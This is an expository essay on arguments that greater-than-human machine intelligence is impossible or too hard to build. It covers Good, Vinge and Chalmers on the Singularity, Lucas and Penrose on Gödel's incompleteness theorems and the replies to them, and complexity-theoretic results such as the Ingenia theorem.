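# Arguments that greater-than-human machine intelligence is impossible or too mysterious to build

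## The two assumptions and the ways to deny them

The technological Singularity is a predicted break in history that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Most people who write about it expect that intelligence to run on a computer, though an improved human mind would also count. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in the early 1980s, borrowing it from the physics of black holes. *Singularity 101*, a popular introduction by Anissimov and Mijic, explains that physicists' models break down past a black hole's event horizon, and that human forecasts would break down in a similar way because nobody can work out what a smarter mind will do without being that smart.

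In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000, and he expected the first one to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

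One objection Good answered came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people already produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost, and that clever people like Bowden had overlooked what would happen next.

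Nearly thirty years later, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave the idea its best-known form. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and named several ways it might happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks and their users might do so together. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the pair counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

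All of this rests on two assumptions. The possibility assumption is that greater-than-human intelligence can exist, in a machine or in an improved human mind. The engineering assumption is that people can create it deliberately. Neither Good nor Vinge lists these assumptions, and the division is an interpretation of their texts, but each relies on both. Good describes an ultraintelligent machine without showing that one could exist, and his chain of ever better designers has to begin with a machine that humans made.

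Without the engineering assumption there is no Singularity, even if greater-than-human minds are possible. Such minds might exist on another planet, or evolve here in a few million years, without bringing any laboratory closer to building one. An article on Scroll.in raises this doubt, arguing that self-improvement may begin only at a level well above human intelligence, in which case "we might not be smart enough to build such machines". A critic who refutes the possibility assumption also refutes the engineering assumption, because nobody can build what cannot exist.

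Vinge comes close to conflating the two assumptions when he writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argues that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This would explain why nobody will stop trying, but it doesn't show that anybody will succeed.

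### Two routes, and what blocking one of them achieves

Since a machine or an improved human mind would satisfy either assumption, an objection to one route leaves the other open. Good (1962) recognized this early, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, when he considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If it did, machines would be wonderful at retrieving information, and would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He wrote that the main hope of explosive progress would then lie with "specially bred men and women". The breeding proposal has aged badly, but the logic is sound. Good thought there was probably no ceiling, and added that if there was one, it might last only until the specially bred geniuses set to work on it.

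Vinge thought the human route was probably the easier of the two, arguing that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He called it Intelligence Amplification and included everything from better interfaces to a doctoral student with a good workstation. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational ways of enhancing a brain, as well as implants. He doubts that they would go very far, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may impose limits. He therefore treats enhancement that keeps a biological core as at best a first stage.

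Denying the possibility assumption outright requires ruling out both intelligent computers and improvements to the human brain. A proof that computers can never think wouldn't rule out improving the brain with genes or drugs, and not knowing enough about the brain to improve it wouldn't by itself rule out an intelligent computer.

### What Vinge made of the critics

Vinge was already aware of impossibility arguments, which claim that something can never be done, rather than that it is hard, distant or unwise. "Well, maybe it won't happen at all", he writes, citing the "widely respected arguments" of Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who holds that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do, and John Searle, a philosopher who denies that running a program is enough for a mind. The bibliography in the symposium version of the essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993),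 lists Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* and Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs", and directs readers to a reprint of Searle's paper that comes with "an excellent critique".

Vinge does not answer either man. He reports that participants at an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. The workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", and Vinge admits that people who attend such an event are not especially open to the opposite view. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that such minds are possible.

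They disagreed about hardware. Most accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than was generally believed, in which case the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than the computers of 1992. If that minority is right, Vinge says, or if Penrose or Searle is, "we might never see a Singularity". He predicts that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that further progress required. The world would have very powerful computers and appear to be in a golden age, but nothing would ever "wake up" and progress would end.

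### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divides the argument differently. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what most writers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades after AI+.

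Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers assumes that those who have a capacity will use it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. So the qualified forecast that there will be AI amounts to a claim that people are able to make it, which is the engineering assumption for one level of intelligence.

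Chalmers divides the question by level, while the two assumptions divide it by the kind of doubt. Both kinds of doubt can be raised about his first premise. He supports it partly with an argument from brain emulation, a computer simulation close enough to reproduce roughly how the brain behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI. The first of these claims is about what can exist, and the second is about what people can do. His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence with no forethought, so humans, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. A critic can accept the history and still reject the inference, perhaps on the grounds that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck.

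Chalmers's list of what might go wrong above the human level divides the same way. Humans may already be at or near the upper limit of intelligence, which would make the possibility assumption false. Or higher intelligence may be possible but humans may not be clever enough to create it, which would make only the engineering assumption false. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound. He worries more about diminishing returns, where each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller gain at the next step. This section can leave aside arguments about how fast intelligence would grow, such as those in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), because Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and says his reasons do not make a Singularity physically impossible.

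### Four senses of "cannot"

People who say that a machine cannot be more intelligent than a human may mean any of four things, and different evidence bears on each.

People who call greater-than-human machine intelligence impossible may mean that the idea contradicts itself, as the idea of a largest whole number does. No amount of money or new discovery would let anyone write that number down. This is the strongest kind of objection, but it fails if any of its premises is false.

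People who call greater-than-human machine intelligence impossible may mean that it violates the laws of physics. Chalmers discusses a scenario in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, who themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite within four years. The laws of physics as currently accepted forbid infinite speed, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is anywhere near the speed or intelligence they allow. A physical objection threatens the possibility assumption only if it puts the limit at or near the human level.

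Or they may mean that building such a machine is impractical. Good estimated in 1965 that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. He did not expect anyone to provide that much. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and guessed that funders might provide a thousandth of that, a "millikeynes" of £100 million. He thought even this would be hard to raise without building the machine first. The ten orders of magnitude that worried some guests at the 1992 workshop are a similar obstacle. This kind of "cannot" applies only to a particular time, because prices and hardware change.

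Finally, they may mean that greater-than-human intelligence is too mysterious to build, because humans will never understand minds well enough to build or improve one. Like the practical objection, this claim denies only the engineering assumption, since something that nobody understands can still exist.

Writers often shift from one of these senses to another. Vinge speaks of arguments against the "practicality" of machine sapience, but that word understates Penrose's view, which would apply to any computer, however expensive.

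### Intelligence, consciousness and spirituality

Intelligence here refers to what a system can do, and consciousness to whether it experiences anything. Greater-than-human machine intelligence is a machine that outperforms the best humans across most intellectual tasks, whether or not it is conscious. Good separated the two in 1962, when he considered the objection that machines lack motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. He added that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all, but his point about missiles does not depend on this.

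For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence "wholly in terms of behavior and behavioral dispositions", where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block object that a perfect copy of human behaviour might still lack consciousness or understanding. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he can set the objection aside because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or understood anything.

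Vinge is less careful. He describes his computers as "awake", and in the future where his prediction fails, nothing ever "wakes up". He seems to have conceded more to Searle than he had to, because even if Searle is right that a program is not enough for a mind, programs could still be good at designing computers, which is all that Good's explosion requires.

Spirituality concerns a person's relation to God, or to whatever else that person holds sacred. William Dembski uses the word in this sense when he complains that talk of "spiritual machines" rests on an impoverished idea of the spiritual. A machine might be highly intelligent without having any such relation, and many devout people are of average intelligence. However, what Anissimov and Mijic call the Imago Dei objection, in *Is superhuman intelligence feasible, or even desirable?*, does draw a conclusion about intelligence from a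 religious premise. It holds that if God made humans in his own image, it is doubtful that humans could make something superior, and that if a superior being were possible, God would presumably have made people that way to begin with.

### What counts as proof

A single instance, called an existence proof, is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Good gives a small example. In the early days of computers, he recalls, people liked to say that a computer will do only what it is programmed to do. Then programs began to prove elementary theorems, and some of the proofs were better than the programmers would have thought of. To show that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal, where OA and OB are the equal sides, one program compared the triangle with itself in reverse. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle between them is the same, so triangles AOB and BOA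 are congruent and the angles at A and B are equal. This refuted the claim that a program never finds a proof its makers would have missed. It did little to support the case for machines with general intelligence, because an existence proof refutes only the claim it contradicts, not a broader one.

The same rule exposes arguments that prove too much, meaning they would also rule out something known to exist. If someone argues that no arrangement of matter can reason, a materialist, who holds that everything is physical, can point to the human brain and conclude that the argument contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet. This reply will not persuade someone who believes that a nonphysical mind does some of the reasoning. Chalmers sees little evidence for that view but does not consider the matter entirely settled. Human brains also show only that human-level intelligence is possible,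 so they do not support the further step to greater-than-human intelligence.

Even if every argument against the possibility assumption failed, however, the assumption would still be unproved. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines went through the objections known to him and dismissed them, but *What if computers could think?* quotes his admission that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view. Chalmers claims to have answered Penrose and Searle elsewhere, and he still offers emulation and evolution as separate grounds for thinking that AI can exist.

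The claim that minds are too mysterious to build fails if people can build a mind without understanding it. Some believers in the Singularity have accepted that building one requires understanding. Anissimov and Mijic respond to the jibe that programmers who cannot write a decent operating system will hardly produce a superintelligence. They answer that artificial intelligence can succeed if it one day has an organizing theory, and they admit that it has none. Vinge preferred the human route partly because it spares people the job of "figuring out what we really are". Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that designers need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, or both. But he did not think they had to solve every problem about meaning first, because an artificial neural network might learn meanings as a child does, through reward and correction, and its teacher would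 need no more theory than a child's teacher. In a note to the 1962 essay, he suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement precisely when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of the decision.

Evolution is a precedent against the claim that a mind must be understood before it can be built. It produced human minds without understanding anything, though it took billions of years. A critic therefore has to show both that minds are mysterious and that people cannot build one by trial and error in a reasonable time. Vinge writes about figuring out what we are, but he could also imagine people succeeding by trial and error. The researchers in his essay are as surprised as anyone when their machine comes to life, and protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

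## Gödel's theorem as a limit on machines

Penrose, one of the two critics whom Vinge cited but did not answer, bases his argument on a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had already argued in 1961 that the theorem proves no machine can do everything a human mind can do. If Lucas is right, a machine that matches the mind in every respect is logically impossible, so better hardware and software will never produce one.

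### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether each step of a proof follows the rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction on the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

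Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any system T with enough arithmetic, he could construct a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". Suppose T did prove G. Checking a proof is a calculation, and T is strong enough for calculations, so T would also prove that a proof of G exists. But G is equivalent to the denial of that, so T would also prove the negation of G and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to that claim.

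The first incompleteness theorem generalizes this. Any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor disproved. Gödel needed slightly more than consistency to show that T does not prove the negation of G, but J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence. Although G is unprovable in T, a logician can always add it to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves G trivially and has a new Gödel sentence of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, it is a common misunderstanding that the theorem shows some truths to be unprovable in an absolute sense.

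The second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning about G is elementary enough to formalize in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove G, which it does not. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, at least in the form Gödel used.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that a machine has a finite number of parts, and so a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. With enough time and paper, anyone could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Whatever the machine can produce as true is therefore a theorem of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can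 see that the sentence is true. Lucas concludes that the mind can do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer might respond by adding the missing sentence to the machine. Lucas replies that this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. The engineer could program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences to itself forever, but it would have to follow a finite rule, and the system that includes the rule is also incomplete. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the believer in mechanism first specifies a machine, and Lucas then finds the sentence it cannot prove. The opponent may change the machine as often as he likes but must eventually settle on one.

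Alan Turing (1950) had considered this argument a decade earlier in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he called it the mathematical objection and gave it little weight. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that catching out one machine is only a "petty triumph", with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas has a fair answer to the second point. A model of the mind has to be one particular machine, so he only needs to show that each machine fails individually.

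Turing's remark about mistakes is harder to dismiss. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and a machine that errs as people do may not be consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that humans are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas objects that an inconsistent system would prove anything, while people who notice they have contradicted themselves take something back. He compares their errors to a machine's occasional malfunctions, not its normal operation.

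This describes people well, but it leaves Lucas with a choice between two formal systems. The first would reproduce everything a person asserts, including mistakes, so it may be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. The second would reproduce only what the person would assert if they made no errors. It may well be consistent, but nobody has written it down, so nobody has seen its Gödel sentence or recognized it as true.

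### Penrose's version and his physics

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and expanded it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concludes, more carefully than Lucas, that human mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truths. An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can follow, and it is sound if it yields only truths. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, but it leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

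Penrose tries to rule this out. In the reconstruction of his reasoning by Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, people could examine the algorithm's axioms and rules one at a time. They would recognize the axioms as true, since they believe them, and they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. So they would see that the whole algorithm is sound.

Chalmers objects that Penrose pictures the algorithm as something like a logic textbook. It might instead be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the simulation itself, in which case nobody could look at one and see that it was valid.

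Penrose also wanted to explain how a brain could do what no computer can. Most known physical laws are computable, so he looked for an exception and chose the collapse of quantum states. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in several states at once until it "collapses" into one. Penrose proposed that gravity causes the collapse and that the outcome is neither random nor computable. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

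Penrose's claim that the brain needs non-computable physics does not support his argument from Gödel, because that argument is his main reason for making the claim. Chalmers notes that a reader who rejects the Gödel argument has little reason to accept the physics. Even if Penrose is right about the brain, his proposal rules out only computers as a route to human-level intelligence. If neurons can use non-computable physics, engineers might someday build a device that uses it too, so greater-than-human machine intelligence could still be possible.

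### Who knows that the machine is consistent?

The standard reply to Lucas and Penrose goes back to a 1960 paper by Putnam. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if T is consistent, and T proves this conditional too. To outdo the machine, the person has to know that T is consistent.

Few mathematicians doubt that a simple system such as Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a machine with stronger axioms can also reach that conclusion, by proving it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes a hierarchy of such systems, in which second-order arithmetic proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, third-order arithmetic proves that of second-order arithmetic, and so on.

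Lucas's argument requires people to have the advantage over every machine, including any that might match their own minds. Chalmers asks what we should expect if some consistent system F did capture human reasoning. F could prove that its Gödel sentence is true if F is consistent, but it could not prove the sentence itself or that F is consistent. People would then be able to follow Gödel's proof but unable to tell whether F was consistent from a description of it, perhaps as complex as the brain, and nothing in human experience conflicts with this.

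Koellner gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. Adding the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom produces a system that is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was true, and the Clay Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. Someone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could settle every conjecture of the same logical form, which no computer can do. An argument that starts by assuming people have this ability therefore already assumes its conclusion, that people can do something no computer can.

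Lucas argues that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency, partly because we must assume we are consistent "if thought is to be possible at all". That may be a good reason to make the assumption, but it doesn't mean we know the assumption is true.

Penrose's 1994 book contains a second argument that relies more heavily on this assumption, and Chalmers considers it much better than the first. Suppose I know that a system F captures my reasoning. I also know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. I therefore know that F with the extra axiom "I am F" is sound, and that this larger system's Gödel sentence is true. But the larger system cannot prove that sentence, and by supposition I can do no more than the larger system can. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no such F exists.

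Chalmers blames a different assumption, that a reasoner can be certain of its own consistency. Gödel's method can produce a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". A reasoner that believed the sentence would also believe that it believed it, and so would contradict itself. A consistent reasoner therefore does not believe the sentence, which makes the sentence true. But a reasoner that is certain of its own consistency can follow these steps, so it will come to believe the sentence and contradict itself.

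The derivation requires only that the reasoner can do arithmetic, use ordinary logic and keep track of its own beliefs. The reasoner need not be a computer, so an immaterial soul that was certain of its own consistency would run into the same contradiction. Chalmers therefore rejects the assumption of certainty and concludes that perhaps we are sound, but "we cannot know unassailably that we are sound".

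Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, suspects a related fault. The argument seems to apply the notion of truth without restriction, even to sentences about truth itself, which leads to paradoxes like the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, agrees that the argument requires a notion of truth without the usual restrictions.

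### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel thought his theorems had consequences for the mind, but he claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions to equations, that it can never solve. He allowed that both might be true.

Here "the mind" means an idealized mind that never makes a mistake or runs out of time. Suppose a machine produced exactly the mathematics that such a mind could prove. Since the mind proves only truths, the machine would be consistent, so by the first theorem it would miss some truth, and the mind would miss it too. Gödel called his either-or conclusion a "mathematically established fact".

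Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, because he thought reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. But he did not claim to have proved it. He accepted that a machine might match human mathematics exactly, in which case people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was true. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion in a 1967 reply to Lucas, before Gödel's lecture had appeared in print. He argued that, for all anyone has shown, a person may be a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer), but if so, that person cannot find out which one.

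William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson later turned this into theorems, which Koellner states in a formal theory of arithmetic, truth and what an idealized mind can prove. The theory favors Lucas's side by assuming that the mind can prove every truth of elementary logic, even those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Within the theory, the mind cannot know of any particular machine that it is that machine. But Reinhardt proved that the theory is compatible with the mind being a machine, and Carlson proved that it is compatible even with the mind knowing that it is a machine, without knowing which. So Lucas's conclusion does not follow from the theory's axioms, although Koellner thinks they include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed.

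### A theorem about machines that people trust

Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospective on his original paper, concedes that a theorem of Turing's would have been easier to prove and applies more directly to computers. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use this kind of question to derive a new limit, but state explicitly that it does not separate human reasoning from AI in general.

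The result depends on their definitions. An AI system takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains. It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. A group of people *trusts* it if every member assumes that it is accurate. It is a *human-level reasoning system* if it has a nonzero probability of solving each instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. Their main theorem is that an AI system that is accurate and trusted by some group of people cannot be a human-level reasoning system. This holds in particular for verifying programs, planning, and determining whether a path connects two points in a network.

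The proof for program verification is short in its simplest case, where the system A always finishes and never acts at random. A's task is to determine whether a given program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program always stops, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate A cannot answer that the program always stops, because that answer would be false. So the program stops, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot give the correct answer.

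One variant of the theorem adds a time limit. For any number of steps, there is a program that people who trust A can quickly prove will not stop within that many steps, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost that long itself. Another variant allows the system to give probabilities, as long as it always finishes and its probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. There is then a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which the system still abstains.

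These theorems avoid the gap in Lucas's argument by making the missing premise part of a definition. People who trust A need only assume, not know, that it is accurate, so their proof is no more reliable than that assumption. The definitions also have the odd consequence that an accurate machine nobody trusts might count as a human-level reasoning system, but would stop counting as one as soon as somebody trusted it, even though the machine itself had not changed.

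The standard is also very demanding, since a machine that outperformed everyone at everything else would fail it because of one program written about that machine. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their theorems concern the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A second AI that assumed the first was accurate could also solve the problem the first one failed, though it would face a similar program about itself.

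### Can arithmetic verify itself?

Lucas also relied on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arguing that a consistent machine cannot assert its own consistency but a mind can. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, denies that machines are restricted in this way, arguing that the theorem is correct but logicians have misread it.

Gödel expressed the consistency of Peano arithmetic as the sentence "for every number x, x is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1". The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of structures that contain additional, "non-standard" numbers. In those structures "every number" includes the non-standard ones, and in some of them a non-standard number meets the formal definition of a code for a proof that 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. Artemov concludes that Gödel's sentence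 is a stronger claim than consistency, which concerns only real, finite proofs.

He replaces the sentence with an infinite series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1, nor is 1, nor is 2, and so on. To prove the series he uses what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a procedure *s*, which takes any number and computes a proof of the corresponding statement, and one ordinary proof that *s* always succeeds. His main theorem is that Peano arithmetic contains such a proof:

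PA ⊢ ∀x [s(x) : Consistent(x)]

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that for every *x*, *s*(*x*) is a proof that *x* is not the code of a derivation of 0 = 1. Given a derivation, *s* identifies its most complex formula and uses a definition of truth that works for formulas up to that complexity. It then shows, line by line, that every formula in the derivation is true by this definition. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, it cannot be one of the lines.

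Artemov acknowledges that a much cruder procedure also passes the formal test. It checks whether x is the code of a proof that 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the check as its proof. If so, it derives the statement that x is no such code from the contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction. The formula alone is therefore no evidence of consistency, and a mathematician has to judge that *s* embodies a real argument. Artemov answers that the usual reading of Gödel needs a similar judgement, because arithmetic does prove a formula, devised by Rosser, that resembles a statement of consistency.

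If Artemov is right about what consistency means, then a formal system can do what Lucas thought only minds could do, and one of the supposed differences between them disappears. Lucas's main argument is less affected, because Peano arithmetic still does not prove G, and he can still point to it as a sentence the machine cannot prove. Artemov's theorem also does not establish whether a system as complex as a mind is consistent.

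### From a missed sentence to a weaker mind

If Lucas's argument worked, nobody could construct a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. That would not show that people reason better than every machine, and a Singularity does not require a machine with the same abilities as humans. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to be better than people at designing machines, and nobody has shown that this involves proving its own Gödel sentence.

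Lucas wrote that the issue is not "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same". He granted that machines are superior in some respects and that the question on which they fail is trivial. People have blind spots of the same kind. For example, Lucas could not consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but that does not show that they are better philosophers than Lucas.

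He allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact might "begin to have a mind of its own". He would no longer have called it a machine, but would have said that its makers had created a mind, much as parents do. So his argument doesn't rule out people building a mind, and it sets no limit on how intelligent that mind could be.

Defenders of the possibility assumption can answer the argument from Gödel's theorem by pointing out that no one has shown that people can recognize the consistency of every machine that might match them. They don't have to prove that the mind is a machine. Repairing the argument would require an axiom that goes beyond Koellner's theory without simply assuming that people outdo computers. Gödel hoped that a solution to the paradoxes about truth would one day supply the proof. Even then, its author would still have to show that a machine that cannot prove its own Gödel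 sentence must also be worse than people at some task that matters to a Singularity, such as designing computers.

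## Mathematical arguments that human-level intelligence cannot be learned or modelled

Lucas and Penrose tried to show that no program could do everything a human mind does. Two more recent arguments concern how people would obtain such a program. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that one could exist, but say they have proved that nobody can find it in a realistic time by training a machine on human behaviour. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith maintain that human intelligence comes from a kind of system that no mathematics can model adequately, and conclude that AGI is impossible because computers run mathematical models. If either argument is sound, the engineering assumption is doubtful, whether or not the possibility assumption is true.

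### Problems that take too long

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as n² or n³, and intractable if no method does. Even when *n* is only 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish the second.

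Researchers usually argue that a problem is intractable by showing that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that training even a tiny neural network is NP-hard. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights. The network in their theorem has two hidden units and one output unit. The problem is to determine whether any choice of weights makes it classify every example in a given list correctly.

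As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains, this result concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method will fail on some lists of examples, but those need not include the lists that engineers actually use. The theorem does show that good weights can exist even when nobody has a reliable way to find them. Engineers have since trained networks with billions of weights, so a worst-case result alone does not show that a particular training job will fail.

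### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of having its rules written by hand. They give Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists.

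Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person showed in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and *n* is the maximum length of a situation. The examples come from a distribution D, the pattern of probabilities that governs which pairs turn up and how often. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, for an algorithm *A* that satisfies

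Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

when *s* is a situation drawn from D. On the left is the probability that *A* responds as a person might. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice of behaviour would do so. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them in any given situation, chance is 1%, and *A* has to beat 1% by the margin ε(n).

This margin only has to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed *d* once *n* is large enough. With *d* = 2 and *n* = 100, a margin of 0.01 percentage points is enough. Ingenia also doesn't have to produce such an algorithm every time, only with a non-negligible probability, δ(n). Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose such weak requirements, because if meeting even these is intractable, building a good imitation of a person should be harder still.

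Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here every example consists of a string of *n* digits and a label, 0 or 1. Somebody promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most *k* digits predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that size is right with a probability above

1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ))

where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, the advantage over guessing is at most about one in a thousand for *n* = 100, and about one in 10³⁰ for *n* = 10,000. It looks as if anyone could tell perfect prediction from mere guessing, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, given standard assumptions like P ≠ NP. The difficulty is that the perfect program may exist and still be impossible to find.

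Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. We give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the labels as behaviours, and test the algorithm it produces on fresh examples. We repeat this many times and keep the algorithm with the best score. Even if M succeeds in only one run out of a hundred, 500 runs will include a success more than 99% of the time. If the best algorithm clearly beats guessing, the perfect program exists, because otherwise no program of that size could have done so. If it doesn't, the perfect program almost certainly does not exist. The whole procedure takes a tractable number of steps, so M would let us solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara showed that no method can do this, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

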